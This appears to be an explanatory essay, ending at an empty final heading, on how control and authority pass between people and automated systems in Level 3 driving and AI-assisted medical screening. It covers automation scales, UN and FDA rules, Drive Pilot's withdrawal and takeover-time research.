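# How control passes between people and machines in automated driving and AI-assisted diagnosis

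## What it means for control to pass between a person and a machine

Transfer of control is the passing of a task, or part of one, between a person and an automated system. Pilots and power-station operators have dealt with it for decades, and it now also matters in automated driving and in medical diagnosis assisted by artificial intelligence (AI). "Control" here means acting on the task itself, such as steering the car or deciding what a scan shows.

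A car on a motorway is steering and setting its own speed while the person in the driver's seat reads email. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings the system needs, so the car sounds a chime and displays a message to take the wheel. Engineers call this signal a takeover request. The driver has seconds to look up, work out what is happening and steer. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop.

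In breast screening, control also passes from machine to person, but with much less urgency. An algorithm scores a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for how likely it is to show cancer. In one arrangement researchers have studied, the algorithm decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images. This is called deferral. The radiologist may open the image that afternoon or several days later, compare it with earlier ones and ask a colleague.

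In both automated driving and AI-assisted diagnosis, a person takes over when the machine reaches the limit of what its designers trust it to do. It is less clear whether the right to decide and the blame for a bad outcome pass to the person along with the task, and much of the argument in both fields is about this question.

### Symbiosis as a model

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), an early account of people and computers working closely together, took the word "symbiosis" from biology. It began with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree. Licklider, an American psychologist, hoped to couple people and computers about as tightly. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding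 data, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements. A machine could do most of that. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the very improbable situations for which nobody had written a program. Licklider also gave the computer some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but expected it to keep "a clearly secondary status" there, which an algorithm exceeds when it clears mammograms by itself.

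Licklider defined partnership between people and machines narrowly. He excluded tools that merely extend the human arm or eye, because the person still supplies all the initiative. He also excluded the "semi-automatic" systems of the 1950s, whose designers had aimed at full automation, fallen short, and left people to do whatever they could not automate. A driver who sits waiting for a takeover request looks much like the operators of those systems, although Licklider also reserved the handling of rare events for people. He did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He guessed that it would take five years to develop and be used for fifteen, then added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500, after which machines might do most of the thinking alone.

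To call a system symbiotic is to claim that a person and a machine depend closely on each other and are good at different things. The term does not imply that the machine has interests or understands the person, or that the person is sure to benefit. Flemisch and Baltzer (2022), in *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration*, point out that most writers on technology adopted only the positive meaning of symbiosis, whereas in nature one partner may gain nothing or be harmed. They also ask whether the partners can separate again, as a rider and horse can but the two halves of a centaur cannot. Satellite navigation falls somewhere between these two cases, since it finds the way better than many people can and heavy use may weaken a person's own ability to navigate.

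Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) still use the word "symbiotic" for cars. In *Symbiotic AI*, they imagine drivers who remain "in control" with the support of a symbiotic relationship with AI. Their short position paper poses research questions and reports no experiment. "Symbiotic" also does not specify whether the driver or the car's software prevails when they disagree, so we need a more exact vocabulary to describe control.

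### Supervisory control and the scales of automation

Much of that vocabulary comes from work on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people could operate remote vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms to search underwater and recover objects. In supervisory control, the arrangement most closely associated with this work, the machine does the task for a while under restricted conditions, and a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. An operator on a ship might instruct an arm on the seabed to unscrew a nut, watch it turn, and take the control stick if the grip slips. The stick and the arm may be in different positions when the operator takes over, so designers need to provide a way to realign them before the operator's movements can guide the arm correctly.

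Sheridan and Verplank also separated two ways of dividing work. Under shared control, person and machine act on the same task at the same time, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both apply force to the steering wheel. Under traded control they do the same task at different times, and a takeover request is one way of making the trade. Their best-known contribution is a scale of ten levels of automation. In the form that later authors usually print, it runs as follows:

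1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines.
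10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The same suggestion appears on the same screen at levels 5 and 6. If the supervisor doesn't respond, perhaps because they are busy or distracted, the machine takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Carmakers and regulators mostly use a different scale, from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency help. At Level 1 the car either steers or sets its speed. At Level 2 (assisted driving) it does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. At Level 3 (conditional automation) the car drives itself within set conditions, and a person must take over when asked. At Level 4 (driverless operation) it also reaches a safe state without a person's help, and at Level 5 it has no limits on where and when it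 can drive. The limits at Levels 3 and 4 are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is built for.

Medicine has a coarser division, set out by the American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes that US doctors use. It calls software assistive when it detects relevant data without analysing them, for example by marking a spot on an image. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data and gives the clinician a meaningful result, such as a risk score. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion with no clinician involved at the time. The association divides autonomous software into three levels according to what a clinician must do afterwards. At the lowest level, nothing happens until a clinician acts on the conclusion, so software can be fully autonomous in reading an image and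 still be unable to start treatment. At the middle level, the software starts the next step and alerts a clinician, who can override it. At the highest level, the software also starts the next step, but the clinician must take the initiative to contest it.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing automation and human control on a single scale. He thinks the ten levels and the SAE levels both suggest that more automation always means less human control, and that full autonomy is the goal. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon make finer cuts than a bare hand could. An airbag has high automation and low human control, a bicycle has low automation and high human control, and a mousetrap has little of either.

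The criticism applies more to how people use the scales than to the scales themselves. SAE presents its levels as descriptions of who does what, and Shneiderman notes that Sheridan expressed surprise in 2000 at how seriously readers had taken the ten levels. The two axes help with diagnosis, where better image analysis can give a radiologist more information without reducing the radiologist's control. They help less when time is short. Shneiderman accepts that airbags and anti-lock brakes leave no room for human intervention, so for those few tenths of a second there is a trade-off between automation and human control, which he wants to avoid.

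### Control, authority, ability and responsibility

A scale of automation describes how much the machine does, but it gives little information about who may decide, who is capable of deciding well, or who is responsible for the result. Human-factors researchers distinguish between control, authority, ability and responsibility. Control is acting on the task. Authority is the recognised power to decide, including the power to give control, take it back or refuse it. Ability is having both the skill to do the task and the means to do it at that moment, such as time, information and an unobstructed view. Responsibility is the duty to see that things go right, and the liability to blame when they do not.

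Authority has two parts that are easy to confuse: permission to do the task and permission to change who does it. A car's software may have permission to steer, for example, while only the driver can switch it on.

A sensible design keeps ability, authority, control and responsibility in proportion. Nobody should be responsible for something they have neither the authority nor the ability to affect, and nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform. Real systems break this rule fairly often, sometimes on purpose. Suppose a driver has dozed off while the car steers itself. The car has control, but the driver still has the authority to take over, because designers and lawmakers have generally wanted a person to be able to override the machine. Under assisted driving, the driver also has the responsibility, but a sleeping driver is unable to exercise either the authority or the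 responsibility.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use a sharper case to question the common principle that the human must always have final authority. The car in front brakes hard and the driver, distracted, does nothing. Should the computer only sound a warning, or should it brake? Let *d* be the chance that the system recognises the danger, *n* the chance that it correctly registers that the driver is not braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds to a warning with the right action. If the system's two checks fail independently of each other, then

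- a warning prevents the accident with probability *d* × *n* × *r*;
- automatic braking prevents it with probability *d* × *n*.

Because *r* is never more than 1, braking does at least as well as warning, and in practice better. With illustrative values of 0.95 for *d* and *n* and 0.8 for *r*, the figures are about 72 per cent for warning and 90 per cent for braking. Inagaki and Sheridan also consider false alarms. These are equally frequent under either design, but a needless warning annoys the driver, whereas needless hard braking may cause a collision from behind. Whether the machine should act therefore depends as much on its false alarms as on the driver's slowness.

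They also distinguish two ways a car can resist a dangerous lane change. With "soft protection", the steering wheel stiffens, but the driver can still turn it. With "hard protection", the car temporarily ignores the driver's steering. The machine takes part in control under both designs, but only hard protection takes authority away from the driver.

Others insist that people keep final authority. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, allows that AI may be a collaborator as well as a tool, provided that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. Shneiderman rejects even the idea of computers as teammates. Both positions fit automatic braking if they concern who should set goals and answer for a system, since people decide in advance when the brakes may act. They are harder to apply to each moment on the road because, by the arithmetic above, a person may have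 no time to use that authority. Theories of meaningful human control try to specify when such authority is more than nominal.

Responsibility is the hardest of the four to locate. In a later presentation, Sheridan asked whether authority and responsibility can always go together. He noted that organisations share both up and down their ranks, and that the human contribution to a failure may come from design, manufacture, maintenance or training as well as operation.

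### Negotiated supervision

If control can pass between a person and a machine without authority passing too, the handover needs rules. In negotiated supervision, control passes through a small set of moves, and either the person or the machine can start the exchange. A machine's "refusal" here is only a condition its designers wrote into it.

| Move | In a car | In diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The car signals the driver to resume driving | The algorithm passes an uncertain scan to a radiologist |
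| Offer | The dashboard shows that automated driving is available | The software displays a finding for the clinician to consider |
| Accept | The driver switches the system on, or takes the wheel after a request | The clinician confirms the finding, or takes on the case |
| Refuse | The system will not start outside its operational design domain, or the driver leaves it off | The clinician rejects the finding, or the software returns an image as unreadable |
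| Time out | Nobody takes over, and the car slows to a stop | Nobody reads the case, and it waits or goes to someone else |

A handover works only if the person's understanding of who has control afterward matches the machine's record. If the driver believes the car is steering but the software has registered the driver as steering, nobody is steering. If both steer, they work against each other, but the car usually remains under some control. A cautiously designed system therefore keeps steering after it requests a handover until it detects evidence that the driver has taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or pressure on a pedal.

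This is one of several arrangements. Emergency braking engages without a request. Shared steering needs no handover because the driver and the machine steer together. Autonomous diagnostic software can report a result without a clinician's involvement, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel who could be asked to take over.

Neither field has moved steadily towards negotiation between person and machine, or from there to full autonomy. Waymo opened driverless taxi rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, five months before Honda began leasing the first production car with approved Level 3 automation in Japan. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, while most of the software that radiologists use continued to assist them.

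### Where the two fields part company

The most obvious difference is that a driver has seconds to respond, while a clinician usually has minutes and sometimes days. Shneiderman similarly contrasts systems that demand rapid action, such as self-driving cars, with medical care, where there may be time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues or probe further. A refusal is therefore much less risky for a radiologist than for a driver whose car is about to reach the end of its operational design domain. The difference is smaller in medical emergencies, since a scan for a suspected stroke is far more urgent than a screening mammogram.

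Driving also requires continuous control, so whoever takes over has to continue from the car's current speed and steering angle and allow for the traffic alongside. Diagnosis mostly comes in separate cases. A service can send one scan to the algorithm and the next to a radiologist, or have both read the same scan independently, without a lapse in control. But feedback is slower in diagnosis. A driver who steers badly feels it at once, while a cancer that both the algorithm and the radiologist missed may not be discovered until months or years later.

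The two settings also differ in how many people are involved. In a private car, the request to take over goes to one driver, who must have both the ability and the authority to do so. In a screening service, one person takes the image, one or two others read it, and another doctor may decide on a biopsy. The managers who chose the algorithm's threshold have already determined how many cases it will pass on. A radiologist who accepts a deferred mammogram takes control of that case, but may have had no say over which cases the algorithm keeps.

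## Deciding what the machine may take over, and under what conditions

A driver who receives a takeover request had as little say as that radiologist in where the machine's work ends. Engineers decided this years earlier, when they defined the car's operational design domain. Every transfer of control depends on an earlier decision about which task the machine will do, in which conditions, and what role remains for the person.

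### The operational design domain in practice

In automated driving, the machine may take over what regulators call the dynamic driving task. They define this as "the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle", in wording reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. Steering and braking are operational functions, and deciding when to change lane is a tactical one. The task excludes choosing the destination, so people still choose it even when nobody is at the wheel.

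The operational design domain then sets the conditions. Under new UN rules, a manufacturer must describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, light, and the other traffic the car can expect, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft.

This description helps little unless the car can detect whether it is inside the domain. A map can supply the location, while cameras and other sensors have to detect rain or faded lane markings. UN Regulation 157, the existing rule for Level 3 lane keeping, allows the system to start only after a deliberate action by the driver. The driver must also be belted in and available, the car must have found no fault in itself, and the surroundings must be suitable. The draft of the new rules also required the system to tell the driver immediately whether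 an attempt to switch it on had worked, so that the driver knows whether the car is steering. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes how Mercedes-Benz and BMW light up the steering wheel in turquoise.

These limits make it possible to release the driver from watching the road. According to UN Regulation 171, which covers assisted driving, only an automated driving system can manage every situation that its makers can reasonably expect within its domain, so only such a system may let the driver disengage. An assisted-driving system may steer just as smoothly on the same road, but nobody has promised that it will cope with whatever happens there.

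Carmakers have their own reason to define the domain tightly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US industry, points out that a loosely defined domain gives a manufacturer more to test. The Alliance also wants manufacturers to be able to extend a domain in small steps without recertifying the whole system. That would suit software that improves through updates, but the owner's idea of where the car can drive itself might then go out of date.

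### UN Regulation 185 and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. It adopted two regulations with the same technical requirements because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and includes the United States, Canada and China. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

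In early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) do so, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027. The secretary of the working party behind the rules also expected January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly a month after the vote. Individual countries can still choose not to apply the regulation from the first day.

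The global technical regulation has no comparable date. Each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations.

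In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN meetings, one of the drafting group's chairs explained that both regulations rely less on a pass-or-fail driving test than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its monitoring of cars after sale, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It consists of claims, arguments for them and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car will always notice heavy rain before the rain blinds the cameras. The argument would explain how the car detects rain and how much margin remains, and the evidence would come from simulation, a test track and public roads.

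The argument must show that the system performs to the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". Both the carmakers' alliance and Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected that the draft provided no way to measure this. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment because a safety case could otherwise become an "unreviewed self-attestation" by the company that wants to sell the car. The alliance accepts that an independent perspective can help, but it wants to allow reviewers from inside the company. It also opposes requiring cars to pass a review before they go on sale, arguing that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical capacity for one.

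Consumer Reports' worry seems to me to have most force in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

Under the 1958 agreement, a public authority has to approve the vehicle, so someone outside the company at least examines the safety case. The same safety case can therefore carry different weight in Germany and in California. A guidance document is meant to make interpretation more uniform, but UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules the vote on it for March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 should take effect.

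### With and without a fallback user

The new rules sort automated driving features into two classes by the role left for a person. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user who will resume driving when asked, while ADSF-2 features do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The classes correspond roughly to Levels 3 and 4.

According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, the UN text reserves the word "driver" for a human who is performing at least part of the driving task. Someone who switches on an ADSF-1 feature stops being the driver in this sense and becomes a fallback user, who must remain able to resume driving. The draft required the car to check continuously that this person was awake and correctly seated. The carmakers' alliance complained that the draft left both terms vague, and that glasses and poor light can interfere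 with the cameras that monitor the person. The test is also undemanding, since someone absorbed in a film would pass it.

If the fallback user doesn't respond, the car must reach what the UN calls a mitigated risk condition, normally a stop. An ADSF-2 feature must do this without relying on anyone. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) corrected a draft passage which implied that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. Under the corrected text, both classes must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave their domain.

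The classes also differ in what happens when a person wants control back. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, worry that the current text could be read as requiring an ADSF-2 car to begin a handover whenever its user asks. Their proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let the handover begin only if the car can establish that the user is available to drive. If a passenger woke up and asked to drive, the car might then keep control. The UN has not adopted this change. If it does, a person's authority to take back control will depend on the car's assessment of whether they can drive, which reverses the usual assumption that a human can always override the machine.

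### Drive Pilot and the retreat from Level 3

Mercedes-Benz tested a narrow domain commercially with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system it launched in Germany in 2022 and brought to the United States in late 2023, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. American drivers could take their eyes off the road only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, by day, in good weather and where the car could read the lane markings. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that they paid $2,500 a year for this. On a highway, a 40 mph limit mostly restricts the system to traffic jams. A commuter who spent half an hour a day in suitable traffic, 240 days a year, would have paid about $21 per hour of eyes-off driving. One who spent ten minutes a day would have paid about $62.

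In Germany, Mercedes's system at first worked only up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h, but S&P Global, a market-research company, still describes a product that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched itself off. Tight limits make it easier to prove that the car drives safely within them, but the car also reaches those limits more often, and each time it hands control back to a person who was doing something else.

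In January 2026, Mercedes confirmed that it would leave Drive Pilot out of the facelifted S-Class. A spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the company did not want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers when a better one was two or three years away. The company also told WardsAuto, a trade publication, that state-by-state certification in the United States was a factor in the decision. Mercedes plans a Level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph, which will need duplicate steering, braking and power supplies in case one fails.

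None of these reasons concerns crashes, so the withdrawal is evidence about price and usefulness. It does not settle whether the handover is safe, and Hua and colleagues found in 2025 that little was known about how safely Level 3 systems perform on real roads.

BMW introduced its own Level 3 system in Germany in 2024 and is likewise dropping it from this year's 7 Series facelift. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too weak to make the technology profitable. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. S&P Global adds that manufacturers are liable while a Level 3 system drives, which gives them another reason for caution.

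The systems that replace these can drive on more roads and at higher speeds, but the driver must again supervise all of it and may no longer look away. Mercedes's new assisted-driving system works on city streets, where Drive Pilot never could, and BMW's Symbiotic Drive allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h.

General Motors is betting on a wider domain for eyes-off driving. It plans to sell an eyes-off system on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, St. John and Householder (2026) report for the Associated Press in *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*. They found no passenger car then in production with eyes-off technology. In GM's simulators, volunteers play Candy Crush on a phone until the car signals them to take over, and researchers measure how many seconds they need to take full control. GM also wants people not to intervene when the system is working properly. The analyst Sam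 Abuelsamid told the reporters that several companies are aiming for highway speeds in 2028, but that it "remains to be seen" where GM will be able to offer its system, because states still approve such systems individually.

### Intended use and autonomous retinal screening

In US medical-device law, the closest equivalent to an operational design domain is intended use, the purpose for which a manufacturer offers a product. Regulators infer it from labelling, advertising and other evidence. The more specific "indications for use" describe the condition and the patients the product is meant for. A company that wants to add a new group of patients may need to submit new evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), much as a carmaker has to show that its system can handle a higher speed.

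In April 2018 the FDA authorised a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, then called IDx-DR, with a narrow intended use. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called retinopathy, long before the patient notices. IDx-DR checks for "more than mild" retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The original authorisation covered photographs from a single model of camera. The FDA advised against using the system on pregnant patients, in whom retinopathy can progress quickly, and on people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. The software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

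Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues reported the software's pivotal trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after a few hours' training. A specialist reading centre judged the same eyes from more detailed images, without seeing the software's results. Of the 819 people with fully analysable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5 per cent. After adjusting for how they had recruited higher-risk patients, the researchers put the figures at 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, above their preset targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent.

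Even with those rates fixed, how often the software's results are right depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. In the trial, about 4 per cent of the people the software cleared (25 of 581) had the disease, as did nearly three-quarters of those it flagged. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that just over half of the referrals were false alarms. A specialist can correct a false alarm at the next appointment, but a patient whose disease was missed is not due to be examined again for a year.

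The authorisation still stands. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed the product LumineticsCore, and the FDA cleared two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. US doctors have had a billing code for this kind of automated screening since 2021. Uptake was slow at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a large database of US insurance claims up to mid-2023 and found about 15,000 for the screening, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. It was still one of the most widely billed uses of medical AI. Unlike Drive Pilot, the screening does a complete and useful job within its narrow limits, because a patient needs the answer only about once a year and nobody has to take over halfway through.

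### Software whose reasoning a clinician can check

Other diagnostic software avoids device regulation altogether because of the role it leaves to the clinician. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
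- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that compares a patient's prescriptions with published guidelines and displays the relevant passage could qualify for the exemption. An algorithm that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it cannot qualify even if it explains its results well. The exemption therefore has little effect on the imaging systems that dominate medical AI.

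The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, unregulated software may now move from narrowing the options to suggesting one. This makes the fourth condition more important, since a clinician who sees a single suggestion has no alternatives to compare it with. The FDA expects developers to explain in plain language what data and logic the software uses, and it does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions that leave no time for review.

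The fourth condition concerns what the software makes possible, so a product can meet it even if a busy doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it. Similarly, a car can confirm that a fallback user is awake without establishing whether they are ready to drive.

### Limits that bind the user and limits that bind the maker

An automated car applies most of its limits itself at the moment of use, while clinic staff have to apply many of the limits on diagnostic software. Drive Pilot would not start in Arizona, even if the driver thought the road was suitable. Diagnostic software can reject a blurred photograph, but clinic staff have to notice that the patient is pregnant. A device's intended use also constrains the manufacturer far more than the doctor, who in the United States may generally use an authorised device on a patient outside its indications if that seems medically right.

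A car can leave its domain within minutes, when fog comes down or the lane markings end. The conditions around a screening programme change more slowly, as a clinic buys a new camera or begins to see older and sicker patients, and staff get no automatic alert when this happens.

Decision support has the fewest conditions set in advance. The law requires that clinicians be able to check the software's reasoning, but lets them decide in each case whether to check it and how much to trust it. Drivers cannot choose the limits of the domain in which an automated driving system operates, but they do decide whether to switch it on, and must then be ready to take over when it signals them to.

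## Calling a driver back to the wheel

A Level 3 car calls its driver back when it nears the edge of its operational design domain or detects a fault. How well the driver copes depends on the distance to the problem, what the driver was doing and the form of the warning. Designers choose the signal, decide how early to give it where the sensors allow a choice, and program what the car does if the driver does not respond.

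### From the request to stable driving

A car approaching roadworks has to detect that the lane markings end before it can issue a takeover request. In simulators, drivers usually look up at the road within about a second and have their hands on the wheel within two. These movements are close to reflexes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready barely changed from one situation to another.

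Understanding the scene takes longer and varies more. The driver has to work out which lane is open, how fast the traffic behind is approaching and whether to brake or steer. The driver then makes the first deliberate input. Many researchers define this as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way, because smaller movements only steady the car.

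Takeover time ends at that input, but the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre and settle into a lane at a steady speed. With a time budget of seven seconds and a takeover time of three, four seconds remain for this. In practice, the steps overlap. A driver can grip the wheel before knowing why the car gave the warning, or brake before looking in a mirror.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

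The version of *UN Regulation No. 157* that took effect in January 2023 covers Level 3 lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand". If a limit is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop completely before that point without the driver's help. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unforeseen problem, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen off a lorry, or a fault that stops it from meeting the regulation.

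The demand must combine a light signal with sound, vibration or both. Within four seconds the warning must escalate and, if the car is moving, include vibration. A film or game on the car's built-in displays has to stop as soon as the demand begins, but this clause does not cover the driver's own phone. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down, but it should not normally stop unless something is in the way.

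If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the start of the demand. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. The ten-second rule does not guarantee the driver ten seconds' notice of a hazard. For a car that drives itself at 130 km/h, the regulation requires the forward sensors to reach only 150 metres, which the car covers in just over four seconds. A stationary lorry might therefore come into range about four seconds before the car would hit it, and the car has to be able to stop for it by itself.

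The driver must remain available. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the belt triggers a transition demand. The system counts someone in the seat as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds it must issue a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep might therefore go undetected for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warnings and at least ten seconds of the demand. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres before it began to stop. The same lapse would be far more dangerous under assisted driving, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

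Drivers can also take control without a request. Steering with enough force for long enough switches the system off. Pressing a pedal also switches it off, but only if the driver is holding the wheel. Otherwise the car keeps steering and issues a transition demand, so that pressing the brake does not leave the car with nobody steering. During a transition demand, the driver can switch the system off by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or mirrors. Once the system is off, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to assisted driving, though it may fade out its steering support.

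The regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system "at any time", but later clauses let the system keep some authority, as well as control, for a few seconds when there is a risk of a collision. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input, which Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection. It may also delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the risk of a collision.

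### How long drivers take

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the experiments that made seven seconds a common time budget in later research. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h and told them the system was flawless. While each driver did a visually demanding task on a screen, the car in front swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would reach the wreck, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same route manually, with no warning.

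The researchers excluded four drivers because the crash scene had drawn their attention, leaving 28. Drivers given seven seconds acted later than those given five. On average, they first braked deliberately after 3.10 seconds, compared with 2.06, and first steered after 3.65 seconds, compared with 2.27.

Most handovers should be less urgent than this. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied drivers who had no reason to hurry, such as when a car approaches its planned motorway exit. Their 26 participants either watched the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to resume control. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more. A later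 paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, reports that removing time pressure added a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver was doing.

The slowest driver may not have needed all 25.7 seconds, but a car that allowed only the average time would have begun to stop while many of these drivers were still getting ready. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to plan for the whole range of drivers and to be wary of figures from emergencies.

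*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, with 520 takeover times from 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each time is the average for a group of drivers under one experimental condition, rather than a single takeover case as Liang and colleagues describe it, so individual times must vary even more. The tasks also differed widely. In one study people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds, while the slowest group had a 60-second countdown.

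Some of the 129 studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of cause. In these comparisons, a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover time, and holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. The rule on entertainment screens may therefore be too weak, because it doesn't turn off the driver's phone. Drivers were also about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Most of the studies tested each person in several conditions, so their averages probably understate how long ordinary drivers would take after months without a request. Age made no consistent difference.

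Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, where a slow response cannot hurt anyone. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. The takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds overall, and the manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably quicker than an owner reading email would be, because companies employ test drivers to watch the road.

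The type of warning matters mainly when the only signal is a light. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, although they had five or fewer studies for each comparison. A driver looking down at a screen can easily miss a light on the dashboard but can hear a sound or feel the seat vibrate. Combining signals brings smaller gains. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to light alone, 2.23 to sound alone and 1.95 to light, sound and vibration together. Warnings that indicated the direction of the hazard did not make drivers faster, but they may have helped them choose the right response.

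### Fast reactions and good takeovers

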